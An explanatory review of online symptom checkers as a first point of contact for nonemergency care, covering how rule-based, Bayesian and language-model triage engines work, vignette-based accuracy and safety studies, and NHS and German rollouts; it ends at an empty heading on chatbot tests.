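# Online symptom checkers as the first point of contact for nonemergency care: triage accuracy, safety and the load on health services

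## What symptom checkers do and where they now come first

A symptom checker is a website or app that takes a person's symptoms and advises them to look after themselves at home, see a pharmacist or doctor, or go to an emergency department. It supports self-triage, in which a layperson decides, with or without a tool, whether, where and how soon to seek care. The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Armies ranked their wounded by triage before hospitals used it for emergency patients, as Naved and Luo recount in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* (2024).

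Symptom checkers grew out of telephone advice lines. In most American nurse call centres, a nurse works through the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, written rules named after the two doctors behind them. Naved and Luo put the protocols' use at 95% of centres and more than 200 million calls. Once software could show the same kind of question on a screen, patients could answer alone, at any hour and without giving a name, but they no longer had a nurse who could ask what an answer meant.

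Advice on urgency does not need a diagnosis. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care whatever the cause. Many symptom checkers also suggest possible conditions, but urgency decides where a person goes next. People now also bring their symptoms to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models.

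Health services and technology companies increasingly offer symptom checkers as the place to start when a problem is not an obvious emergency. Whether they should depends on how accurate and safe the advice is, and on what people do with it. Symptom checkers could add to the work of primary and emergency care if their advice is cautious, or if users distrust it and ask a doctor to check.

### One sore ear, from first question to advice

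A woman of 25 in England with earache on a Saturday evening can use NHS 111 online, the web version of the health service's urgent advice line. Its start page, *Check your symptoms*, lists where she might be directed: 999 (the ambulance number) or A&E (the hospital emergency department), an urgent treatment centre, a general practitioner (GP), a callback from a nurse, a pharmacist, or care at home. People who need help for a child under 5, have complex care needs or need end-of-life care should phone instead.

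The NHS says the website uses the same algorithm as the phone line. That algorithm, NHS Pathways, checks for the most serious problems first. NHS Digital's *How it works* gives the order for telephone calls: consciousness, breathing, choking, fits, and conditions that callers often name correctly, such as a heart attack or stroke. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning.

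The woman has none of these. She gives her location and looks for her ear problem in a list of about 120 topics. Her throat hurts too, but the site handles one symptom at a time, so she picks the one that bothers her most. Each answer then determines the next question. Questions about the most alarming symptoms come first, so a long interview is a good sign. It ends with a disposition, the NHS Pathways term for the kind of help she needs and how soon she needs it. If hers is to see a pharmacist, she is told that but gets no diagnosis. If it were a nurse callback, she would join the same queue as people who phoned. She could not request a callback herself.

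### What each engine does with an unexpected answer

NHS Pathways runs on fixed decision rules. Clinicians write the questions and branches in advance, and the same answers always lead to the same advice. Anyone with access to the rules can trace a bad result to the branch that produced it and correct it. Problems arise when a person's situation fits no branch. On the phone, the health adviser, who is trained but is not a clinician, should ask a clinician if the caller has no single main symptom, and a clinician can take over a call that becomes too complex. According to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, only trained users may operate that system. The woman with the earache is working through the same logic without training or an adviser to help her.

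Fixed-rule tools err on the side of caution when information is missing. NHS 111's algorithms may then send people to a higher level of care than they need, as Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues note in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (2026), the protocol for an evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. Other products limit what users can enter. Under eMed's *Instructions for use*, users of the company's checker pick the closest match from a list and enter only symptoms, such as fever or sneezing, not conditions such as flu.

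Probabilistic disease models start instead with a library of conditions. Ada, a widely used app, first asks for age, sex, a few existing illnesses and the main complaint. It then asks more questions in a chat format and ends with one to five suggested conditions and advice on urgency, as *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes. Ada uses a Bayesian network, a model of the links between conditions and symptoms, to recalculate how likely each condition is after every answer. The starting probabilities are based on how common each condition is. Ada chooses its next question by how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty.

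Infermedica, a company that supplies a symptom-checking engine to other firms, gives a worked example of an ear problem in its developer guide *Diagnosis*. Partway through the interview, the engine ranks an outer-ear infection first at about 17%, followed by an earwax blockage at 11% and a viral throat infection at 6%. It then asks whether the pain increases when the patient presses on the area around the ear. Each answer produces a new ranking and a new question, until the engine is confident enough or the interview has run long. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and Infermedica warns developers that "no" and "don't know" differ mathematically.

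Löwe and Löwe show why with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* (2026). Theirs is a checker for dogs and cats, but the principle carries over. Each disease *d* has a confidence score *C(d)*. After a question about a symptom, the new score is

- *C(d)* × *f* if the answer is yes,
- *C(d)* × (1 − *f*) if the answer is no,
- *C(d)*, unchanged, if the answer is "don't know",

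where *f* is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on how typical the symptom is of that disease. Take two diseases that both start at 0.5, with a symptom typical of disease A (*f* = 0.75) and unusual in disease B (*f* = 0.25). A yes gives A 0.375 and B 0.125. A no gives exactly the reverse. "Don't know" leaves them level. The scores are not probabilities and only their order counts, so an engine that read every "don't know" as "no" would put B on top for no reason.

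Infermedica found that some users would report a symptom at the start and then deny everything related to it, which led its engine to consider unrelated conditions. It responded by having developers mark the opening complaint, so that unrelated conditions appear only when their probability is high. Outsiders have less chance to trace faults in this kind of statistical tool than in one with fixed rules, since Infermedica limits how many conditions it returns in order to prevent reverse-engineering. Statistical tools also ask more questions, and people drop out of long interviews. Naved and Luo cite averages of 29 questions for statistical tools and 17 or 18 for rule-based ones.

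A large language model generates a reply to whatever the user types, using patterns learned from a large amount of text rather than branches or a table of diseases. Because there is no form to fill in, the woman can write that her ear and throat hurt and that she flew home yesterday, and the reply can take all of it into account. But nothing requires the model to rule out emergencies first or to end with one of a fixed list of urgency categories, and a "don't know" has no defined effect. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a 2026 paper on Japanese cases, cites comparisons in which the advice varied materially with the wording of the prompt and the model family.

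Products increasingly combine the approaches. In the service described in Infermedica's *FAQ*, the patient writes free text while a structured assessment runs in the background. That assessment can still end without a recommendation. Clearstep, an American supplier, puts a language model in front of Schmitt's triage rules. Naved and Luo expect such hybrids to do best, but this is still a hypothesis.

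### What counts as accurate, and as safe

The triage level is the urgency category that a tool or clinician assigns. Researchers commonly use four: emergency, urgent, non-urgent and self-care. Products define their levels differently. According to *Implementation of a Standardized Initial Assessment for Demand Management*, SmED, the software behind Germany's service, has four levels: emergency, treatment by a doctor as fast as possible, treatment within 24 hours, and treatment or a phone consultation in the next few days. Of the 22 tools in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, five, including WebMD, separated only emergency from non-emergency care. Choosing between two levels is easier than choosing among four, so accuracy figures for different tools are not always comparable.

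Triage accuracy is the share of cases in which the tool assigns the triage level that researchers take as correct, called the reference standard. A panel of physicians usually sets this standard, but clinicians disagree about the same patient, and no gold standard exists to resolve their disagreements. Hospital records do not help much because, as Naved and Luo point out, they show where a patient went but not whether that was the right place. Shaw and colleagues put the accuracy of digital symptom checkers at roughly 48% to 90%.

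Over-triage is advice more urgent than the case warrants, such as sending someone with an ordinary sore ear to A&E. Under-triage is advice that isn't urgent enough, such as sending someone who is having a stroke to a pharmacist. Under-triage mainly endangers the patient who gets the advice, while over-triage takes up staff time and makes everybody else wait longer.

"Safe" has two meanings in this field. In the first, advice is safe if it is at least as urgent as the case needs, so over-triage always counts as safe. Researchers can assess this using written cases. In the second, a tool is safe if its users come to no harm, which researchers can establish only by following real people afterwards. The two definitions can give different results because users don't always follow the advice. Someone who is falsely reassured may go to hospital anyway and suffer no harm, while someone correctly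 told to go to hospital may stay at home and die.

### A worked example with 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people use a hypothetical symptom checker and 40 of them have emergencies. The tool catches 75% of the emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of everyone else to emergency care.

| | Sent to emergency care | Sent elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not an emergency | 96 | 864 | 960 |
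| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 30 emergencies, misses 10 and sends 96 other people to the emergency department needlessly. Of the 126 people it sends, 30 (about 24%) have an emergency, so the department would see about three people without an emergency for each person with one. The tool is wrong about only a tenth of the people without an emergency, but they far outnumber the people who have one.

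The checker's accuracy on these two levels is 89% (894 of 1,000 users). A tool that never sent anybody to emergency care would score 96% and miss all 40 emergencies. By the "at least as urgent" definition, the checker gives safe advice to 99% of users (990 of 1,000), even though it misses one emergency in four. A single percentage for accuracy or safety is therefore of little use without separate results for emergencies.

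A more cautious symptom checker helps patients but adds to the load on the health service. If the same tool caught 90% of emergencies but wrongly sent 20% of the other patients to the emergency department, it would find 36 emergencies and miss 4. It would also send 192 people needlessly, and only 16% of those it sent would have an emergency. Each of the six extra emergencies found would come with 16 extra needless referrals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the cases it would otherwise miss are and how crowded the department is.

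The share of a symptom checker's emergency referrals that are genuine depends as much on the mix of cases as on the tool. If the original version is given 1,000 written cases, 300 of them emergencies, it sends 225 of the emergencies and 70 other cases to emergency care, so 76% of its referrals are genuine. The same tool would give a different percentage if the proportion of emergencies were different.

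These counts do not measure how much work reaches the health service. That depends on adherence, meaning whether users follow the tool's advice. Some of the 96 will stay at home, and some would have gone to hospital without the tool. Only contacts that would not have happened otherwise add to demand. Some of the 874 people whom the tool sent elsewhere will phone a GP for a second opinion, which can turn sound self-care advice into an appointment.

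### Where they are already the first stop

NHS 111 online launched in December 2017 and had been used more than a million times by May 2019, according to Digital Health's *NHS 111 online hits one million triage since 2017 launch* (2019), which put the typical session at about two minutes. NHS Digital's *NHS 111 online* describes the service as an alternative to the phone line, especially for people who cannot contact their GP or whose surgery is closed.

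Germany followed in early December 2021 with the Patienten-Navi online, on the website of 116117, the national number for out-of-hours medical care. It runs a version of SmED for lay users. Zi, the research institute of Germany's statutory health insurance physicians, adapted SmED from Swiss software. Zi (2022) describes SmED's output as a time frame and a suitable level of care, from ambulance to ordinary practice, with no diagnosis. At first the operators asked every user to phone 116117 afterwards for a final consultation with a professional, according to the launch notice on Männergesundheitsportal (2021), a men's health website. In four pilot regions, a PIN let the adviser see the user's answers.

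The telephone remained the main route. Zi's conference slides, *Patienten-Navi online* (2023), report more than 160,000 telephone assessments a month by October 2023. But algorithms that steer patients are a key feature of the emergency care reform under discussion in Germany, according to *Evaluation of the accuracy, safety, utility and feasibility*, a protocol for testing the self-assessment version in emergency departments.

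In the United States, each hospital group decides whether to offer a symptom checker. Mount Sinai in New York runs one. Naved and Luo checked the websites of 647 health systems, each with at least three hospitals, and found about 50 with a public self-triage tool, six of them for COVID-19 only. Clearstep was the most common supplier, with 13 of the tools. People can use general chatbots whether or not their hospital offers a tool. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026, and researchers have since tested its triage on written cases.

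### The plan for the NHS App

In England, the government wants the NHS App to become the "complete digital front door" to the health service, according to its press release *Managing healthcare easy as online banking with revamped NHS App*. Patients already use the app to book appointments and manage medicines. More than a million can also book directly through it with Smart Triage, a tool from the company Rapid Health, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*.

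In July 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, announced a faster national rollout of its own AI triage tool, My NHS GP. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every NHS App user by April 2028. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that the first 200,000 will be in London. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways. A three-year, £10 billion programme funds the rollout, along with AI notetaking, shared patient records and other projects.

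The tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies and can ask for more detail or photographs. Accounts differ on what happens next. According to NHS England, it either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information to set priorities. In HTN's account, a clinician reviews a summary before the practice contacts the patient by phone or text. The difference matters for safety because a clinician who reads every summary can catch an emergency that the software missed, and a patient sent straight to a pharmacy doesn't get that check.

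NHS England's evidence is one trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients on four sites. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that the evidence did not show how many patients used the tool, whether requests had merely moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, noted that nobody had independently published the 29% figure. These are serious gaps. A shorter phone queue helps people trying to get through, but the practice may still have as much clinical work as before, or more.

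Public interest is also uncertain. In a survey by the Health Foundation, a British think tank, 49% of respondents were willing to use My NHS GP. The foundation's deputy director of policy, Tim Horton, warned in Pulse of "piecemeal adoption" without a long-term strategy for AI in the health service. Shaw and colleagues are concerned about fairness because digital access has worked best for confident users with simple requests, and less well for people with limited digital skills, language barriers, disabilities or an unstable internet connection. They also say there is limited evidence on AI triage at the first point of contact. Their own evaluation should finish by the end of January 2027, about halfway through the first year of the rollout.

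### What health systems hope to gain

NHS England says it wants to end the "8am rush", when patients all phone their surgery at opening time to compete for that day's appointments. Its chief executive, Jim Mackey, wants people to reach the right service first time, whether that is a GP, a pharmacy or advice on looking after themselves at home, so that those most in need of a GP see one sooner. Earlier in 2026 NHS England also called the tool necessary because it lacked the funds to meet demand in general practice by other means, Pulse reported. pharmaphorum's *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App* cites a leaked report in which AI would also let the NHS save money by reining in recruitment targets.

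American health systems similarly hope that patients who start in the right place will need fewer visits. Naved and Luo give the example of a 30-year-old whose knee felt unstable after basketball. Seeing an orthopaedic surgeon first took four steps and cost about $1,500, while seeing a physiotherapist first took three steps and cost about $1,250. They also concede that inaccurate advice could lead to more visits instead, and that as of December 2024 nobody had reported how self-triage tools affect the number of visits, the cost of care or patients' health.

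### Status as medical devices

NHS 111 online and NHS Pathways, the system behind the phone service, are both class I medical devices in the UK. This is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers generally self-declare that they meet its rules. *Symptom checkers*, a UK guidance appendix on medical software, places these tools in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them up to class IIa. In software for laypeople, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis. Software that only signposts users to a GP or A&E is unlikely to count as a device at all. Tools are therefore classed more strictly if they tell users more about what might be wrong, although bad advice on urgency can cause harm even without a diagnosis. HealthHero's *Instructions For Use* covers a commercial triage tool with Bayesian logic that is also registered as class I. NHS England's July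 announcement gave no class for My NHS GP.

European rules have become stricter. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* reports that SMASS, the Swiss product on which SmED is based, was class I under the old EU directive and is class IIb under the regulation that replaced it. In the United States, Naved and Luo wrote in December 2024 that the Food and Drug Administration did not regulate decision software that relies on patients' own reports, though it had circulated several drafts of guidance. Those drafts exempt software that advises a professional who can check its reasoning, an exemption that does not obviously cover tools that advise patients directly.

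HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. 61% found the requirements for clinical evidence too weak, and 65% wanted more checks on products after they reach the market.

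## Tests of symptom checkers on written cases

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of symptom checkers comes from tests on short written descriptions of invented patients, called vignettes. A researcher answers the tool's questions as the patient would, then compares its advice with the triage level that doctors consider correct. The method costs little and puts nobody at risk. It also lets researchers test many tools on the same case, which would be impractical with real patients. However, the results depend on who writes the cases, who enters them and who decides the correct answer.

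### How researchers run a vignette test

Semigran and colleagues at Harvard Medical School compiled the best-known set of test cases for an audit of symptom checkers in 2015. They took 45 cases from textbooks and similar sources. Fifteen were emergencies, 15 needed a clinician less urgently and 15 were suited to self-care. In one, a 30-year-old man has had a painful, swollen right eye for a day, with no injury or change in vision. An examination finds redness and tenderness near the edge of the lower lid.

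Later researchers reused and edited these cases. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, dropped Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which is not prevalent in Britain, and added six cases, including depression and Covid-19. Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, adapted 30 of the cases for Australia and wrote 18 more.

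Each case also needs a reference triage level against which to judge the tools. Usually two or more physicians rate each case and discuss disagreements, but some studies relied on a single triage nurse. Ceney and colleagues used national guidance. Hill and colleagues asked two GPs and an emergency specialist, who moved deep vein thrombosis from emergency to urgent because oral blood thinners had improved its treatment. Sending this patient to an emergency department therefore counted as correct in 2015 but overcautious five years later.

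One person without clinical training generally enters the written cases into the symptom checkers, which ask about things that a short description leaves out. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, the 2020 repeat of Semigran's audit, two physicians added details such as pain severity in advance, and the team agreed on rules for any other gaps.

Finally, the researchers match each tool's advice to their own triage levels. This is difficult when a tool gives separate advice for each possible diagnosis. For a case of appendicitis, the tool Buoy Health advised self-care if the cause was a rotavirus infection and the emergency department if it was appendicitis. Semigran and colleagues counted the most urgent advice in such cases, the 2020 repeat counted the advice for the first diagnosis listed, and Hill and colleagues left the case out. Researchers often also leave out cases that a tool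 refuses to assess, so these refusals do not lower its score. Ceney and colleagues could not complete 52 of their 600 runs, 45 of them because of age limits.

### The 2015 audit and the 2020 repeat

Semigran and colleagues tested 23 tools on 45 written cases, 15 of which were emergencies. Fifteen of the tools gave triage advice, which was correct in 57% of tests overall, 80% for emergencies, 55% for less urgent cases and 33% for self-care cases. The accuracy of individual tools ranged from 33% to 78%. iTriage scored lowest because it recommended emergency care for every case.

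In 2020 researchers in Berlin gave 22 tools the same 45 cases used in a 2015 test. Median accuracy was 55.8%, down from 59.1%. The kinds of mistakes the tools made changed more than their median accuracy did. The table covers only tools that could recommend self-care, 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020.

| Correct level for the case | Correct advice in 2015 | Correct advice in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 79% | 57% |
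| Non-emergency | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care | 46% | 46% |

In 2020 the tools missed 86 of 202 emergencies (43%), sending 80 to non-emergency care and advising 6 to manage at home. The share of self-care cases they sent to emergency departments fell from 18% in 2015 to 3% in 2020, but in both years they sent 54% of self-care cases to some kind of clinician. The tools had become less cautious but no more accurate, and the number of over-triage errors for each under-triage error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

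Some of this decline may come from the test itself. Only eight tools appeared in both years, and five of them improved. One person, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the 2020 cases. The new rule for tools with several diagnoses could only lower the urgency, though it affected just three tools. However, Hill's Australian tests also suggest a decline. On the same measure, the median tool recognised 86% of emergencies in Semigran's audit, 62% in Hill's tests and 52% in the Berlin repeat.

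Hill and colleagues found correct triage advice in 49% of 688 tests. The rate was 63% for emergencies, 56% for urgent cases, 30% for non-urgent cases and 40% for self-care. One tool, Family Doctor, recommended self-care for acute liver failure and non-urgent care for a stroke. Tools that asked for at least age and sex were more accurate than the others (53% against 41%), which is plausible because the likely causes of the same chest pain differ between a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old.

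In the 2020 repeat, when a tool listed the correct diagnosis first, it still gave the wrong triage level 38% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect differences between countries, since a condition that needs a doctor in one health system may be handled by a pharmacist in another. But about a quarter of the errors concerned whether the case was an emergency, and countries should differ less on that.

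### How 58% accuracy becomes 83% safety

Ceney and colleagues ran 50 cases through 12 symptom checkers in early 2020 and obtained 449 pieces of triage advice. They counted advice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the case required.

| Correct level for the case | Accurate | Safe | Pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 71.1% | 71.8% | 149 |
| Urgent | 52.1% | 70.8% | 96 |
| Non-urgent | 54.0% | 87.3% | 63 |
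| Self-care | 48.9% | 100% | 141 |
| All cases | 57.7% | 82.6% | 449 |

The tools' advice was accurate in 57.7% of tests and safe in 82.6%. The difference is 112 pieces of advice that were too urgent and so counted as safe, 72 of them for self-care cases. Nothing is less urgent than self-care, so any advice counts as safe in those cases, even calling an ambulance. Without the self-care cases, the safety figure falls to 75%. Advice for emergencies can hardly be too urgent, so safety and accuracy are practically the same there. The tools gave unsafe advice in 42 of 149 emergency tests (28%).

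Safety fell as urgency rose, which Ceney and colleagues found worrying. The low figure for emergencies is worrying, but the trend is partly a result of how safety was defined. The overall share of safe advice also depends on how many minor cases the researchers include, so a developer could raise it by adding more cases of the common cold.

They also report that 51% of the advice called for more resources than the guidance recommended. This figure is based on the cost of each service, and probably includes choices between services at the same triage level, such as an ambulance instead of a trip to A&E. The over-triage rate was lower, at 25% (112 of 449) on their own triage scores.

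Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps*, used an even more lenient definition of safe advice. Across 200 cases, they graded advice on six levels, from calling an ambulance to care at home, and counted it as safe even if it was one level less urgent than needed. A tool could therefore tell someone who needed an emergency department to see a GP within four hours, and the advice would still count as safe. The seven apps with usable advice were safe in an average of 90.1% of cases. Seven GPs, tested on the same cases in mock telephone consultations, scored 97.0%. The comparison is fair because the same rule applied to both. But the apps' advice was exactly right in only 25.9% of cases, according to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*.

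Two systematic reviews then listed the 90.1% as triage accuracy. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, by Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), covers ten studies and reports accuracy from 48.8% to 90.1%. Without that figure, the highest accuracy would be 66.7%. The range of 48% to 90% that Shaw and colleagues give, mentioned earlier, is nearly identical and may have the same origin. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, by Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues (2023), includes the same figure in its table of 13 studies, but its range does not depend on it because accuracy was 92% in one single-tool study and 27% in another.

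### Symptom checkers, language models and laypeople compared

The most complete comparison is the 2025 review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, which combines 19 studies. Fourteen tested symptom checkers, four tested large language models and four tested people without any tool; some covered more than one group. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers, 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The figures for laypeople are group averages, so the range across individuals would be wider.

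| Correct level for the case | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% (57–100%) | 66.7% (50–86.7%) | 67.9% (57.5–78.6%) |
| Urgent | 53.3% (23–92.2%) | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-urgent | 69.7% (55–82.5%) | 94.1% (87–100%) | 70.8% (68.4–73.2%) |
| Self-care | 42.1% (0–74%) | 10.8% (6.2–16.7%) | 35.6% (25.4–46.7%) |

The brackets give the lowest and highest results; entries without brackets had a single figure in the review. The studies used different cases, so a gap of a few points between columns means little. The language models were mostly versions of GPT from 2022 and 2023, which newer models have since replaced. They advised seeing a doctor in the near future in nearly every case, so they were right on almost all non-urgent cases but very few self-care cases.

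### Why self-care is the weakest category

Self-care is the lowest triage level and emergency care the highest, so any mistake on a self-care case is over-triage and any mistake on an emergency is under-triage. Making a tool more cautious therefore raises its score on emergencies and lowers its score on self-care cases, even if it gets no better at telling the two apart. A low self-care score is thus partly a result of caution.

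Developers have good reasons to over-triage. They may be blamed, and perhaps sued, if their tool misses a heart attack, while an unnecessary appointment costs them nothing. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues attribute over-triage to concerns about patient safety and product liability. Hill and colleagues found four tools that never recommended self-care, so they could not get any self-care case right. Advising someone to stay at home also requires the tool to rule out everything more serious from a few typed answers, with no examination.

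Laypeople have a similar bias toward seeking care. Staying at home with a serious problem could harm them far more than calling a GP about a harmless one.

Self-care cases matter most for added demand on health services. Ceney and colleagues found that the symptom checkers recommended a health service in 52% of these cases, and four in five of those recommendations were for primary care. If users followed this advice, general practice would get most of the extra work, but written cases cannot show whether they would.

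### What people decide without a tool

Wallace and colleagues concluded that relying on symptom checkers could pose significant hazards to patients. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues judged that the tools could not yet replace telephone triage or an in-person consultation. Both reviews mainly compared the tools with doctors or nurses. Only Riboli-Sasco and colleagues included evidence on how well people judge alone, from a Canadian study in which patients' own decisions were right in 58% of cases, against 73% for the tool.

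Many people who use symptom checkers have no physician panel to ask, so the relevant comparison is with their own judgement, which is right about 47% to 62% of the time. A tool that is right 55% of the time looks dangerous next to a panel but falls within that range. A tool makes users less safe only if they follow its advice and that advice is worse than what they would have done without it. The 2025 review therefore neither recommends nor rejects symptom checkers in general, and suggests deciding whether to use one based on the tool and the question.

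A symptom checker that is only as accurate as its users, and makes the same mistakes, doesn't help them, so laypeople's own judgement is a more demanding baseline than it first seems. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* compared 22 symptom checkers from 2020 with 91 laypeople who had each judged the same 45 cases, and split triage into two decisions that people face.

The first decision in triage is whether the case is an emergency. The median layperson recognised 73% of the emergencies and correctly judged that 90% of the other cases were not emergencies. The median tool scored 52% and 93%. Four tools (Mayo, Ada, Isabel and Healthwise) beat the median layperson on both measures and on overall accuracy.

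The second decision is whether the person needs professional care at all. The median layperson correctly identified 90% of the cases that needed care but only 47% of those that did not. Five tools (Healthy Children, the NHS tool, Drugs.com, Healthily and Earlydoc) did better on every measure of this decision. No tool beat laypeople on both decisions.

A tool that helps with one decision may therefore do harm on the other, and users cannot tell which decision their tool helps with. The results also suggest that people need more help recognising minor illness than recognising emergencies. Such help would suit health systems that want to reduce demand, but most tools are weak at providing it.

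The lay baseline is also flawed, because participants read tidy paragraphs in which somebody had already picked out the relevant symptoms, and they were not in pain or frightened. People may judge their own symptoms better or worse than they judge written cases. The baseline does not measure how well people judge symptoms with the help of a tool, which is how they use symptom checkers in practice.

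### Why one tool can score 11.5% and 77.8%

Those are the 2025 review's lowest and highest results for Symptomate, a symptom checker that several teams have tested. The 11.5% comes from Gilbert and colleagues, who also found Symptomate's advice safe in 97.8% of cases, the best result of any app in their study. The same answers can look like the worst or the best among symptom checkers, depending on the measure.

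The results vary partly because the studies used different numbers of triage levels, two in some and six in Gilbert's. The tools also change over time. Symptomate never recommended self-care in the 2015 audit but did in 2020.

Results also depend on who enters the cases. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (2022) tested Healthily, Ada and Babylon with 139 primary care cases, entered by six people. Agreement between them on the triage advice was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Most studies use a single person, so they cannot detect this variation, and few hide the correct answers from whoever enters the cases. In the Australian study, the investigator who entered every case knew them well and could have unintentionally resolved ambiguous answers in favor of the correct result.

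Scores also depend on the reference standard. In the same study of 139 cases, the tools scored significantly better when the researchers replaced the case writers' answers with a combined solution that included the views of three independent GPs.

The written cases also differ from real ones. The man with the swollen eye comes with the results of a physical examination, which someone at home would not have. Textbook cases describe one illness with its typical signs, and rarely mention the other conditions that many patients have. Gilbert and colleagues based about a third of their cases on real calls to NHS Direct, a former telephone advice service, and their team wrote the rest. All the apps gave more appropriate urgency advice on the invented cases. So did the GPs, who also put the correct diagnosis first 15 percentage points more often. This is good evidence that invented cases make both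 apps and GPs look more accurate.

Semigran's cases have also been public since 2015, so developers may have trained their tools on them. Ceney and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, since triage scores did not rise in five years. That argument is fair for triage but weaker for diagnosis, because the median tool in the Berlin repeat put the right condition first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%.

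Sponsorship is another concern. All but one of Gilbert's team worked for Ada Health, and Ada came first in the diagnostic comparison. Four of the seven GPs had once worked for an Ada telehealth service. Independent tests support Ada to some extent, as it was one of the four tools that beat laypeople on emergencies. Doctorlink had the highest score in the review, 90.0%, with an uncertainty range of 69% to 100%, but that score came from a single industry-funded study by Ceney and colleagues.

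Some results hold up across studies. Among tools that several teams have tested, NHS 111 online was one of the best, scoring between 52.2% and 80.0%, with an average of 66.1%. Only Healthy Children, an American paediatric site, did better, at 68.8%, but it hardly counts as a symptom checker because it lists advice for each complaint without assessing the user's answers. Mediktor did poorly every time.

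### Cases in patients' own words

The most developed remedy is to collect real cases instead of writing them. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took theirs from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and verified physicians reply. They gathered 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023, drew posts at random, and kept those in which someone with new symptoms was deciding whether to seek care, leaving out any that relied on photographs or blood results. To match what people ask symptom checkers about, they set quotas, such as five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain. They stopped at 45 cases, corrected typing errors and made no other changes to the wording. Two physicians then set the triage levels.

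The researchers gave these cases to 198 laypeople, 12 symptom checkers and 5 language models, and compared their results with earlier results on Semigran's cases. Laypeople were right about as often on both sets, at 62.4% and 60.9%. But on the patients' own descriptions they did better with emergencies and worse with self-care cases, where their accuracy fell from 46.7% to 34.6%.

The symptom checkers' accuracy rose from 48.9% on one set of cases to 67.8% on the other, and their ranking changed enough that a health service choosing a tool by rank would have made a different choice with each set. Drugs.com fell from first place to joint seventh, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first and Symptomate from joint eleventh to joint third.

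The rise cannot all be attributed to the realistic cases. Two students entered each new case, and the researchers counted it as solved if either got the right advice, whereas the older results came from one person. If each student got 60 of 100 cases right, and 50 of those were the same cases, counting either answer would give 70. The tools were also more than three years newer. The change in the tools' ranking is stronger evidence that realistic cases made a difference, because the generous scoring applied to every tool, although with only 45 cases some changes in rank would happen by chance.

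The new set also seems to contain few emergencies. The published averages fit a mix of about 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergency cases and 13 self-care cases. If that is right, the symptom checkers' 75% accuracy on emergencies is based on two cases. The mix is realistic, because most people who wonder whether to see a doctor do not have an emergency, but at that rate researchers would need over 1,100 cases to collect 50 emergencies. Realistic samples are good for estimating everyday accuracy and the load on primary care. Measuring how often a tool misses a heart attack requires a separate set of emergencies, including ones with unusual symptoms.

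The students also could not ask the people who wrote the posts follow-up questions, so they had no true answer when a tool asked for details that a post left out. This is a serious gap in a test of tools whose main feature is the interview.

The 2025 review recommends that every study use three triage levels, have several people enter each case, and combine the judgments of two independent panels of physicians into a reference standard. Kopka and colleagues also use a score that gives more weight to difficult cases, so that tools that refuse some cases can be compared with tools that accept them all. Using new cases in each study would keep developers from training on the answers. The review also recommends measuring safety in several ways, including harm from delayed treatment and the distress that needlessly urgent advice can cause.

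Tests also go out of date. Between October 2023 and January 2024, Kopka and colleagues could retest only 12 of the 22 tools in the 2020 repeat, because the others had closed, stopped giving triage advice, started charging or been limited to children. Their results are now almost three years old, and developers have since added language models to some products. A health service considering a tool today would need a test of the current version.

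A test of symptom checkers would also need a pass mark. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of under-triage or over-triage, and that developers produce their own evidence for regulators. Until there is such a standard, we can't say whether a tool that misses a quarter of emergencies is acceptable.

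## Tests of general chatbots on written cases

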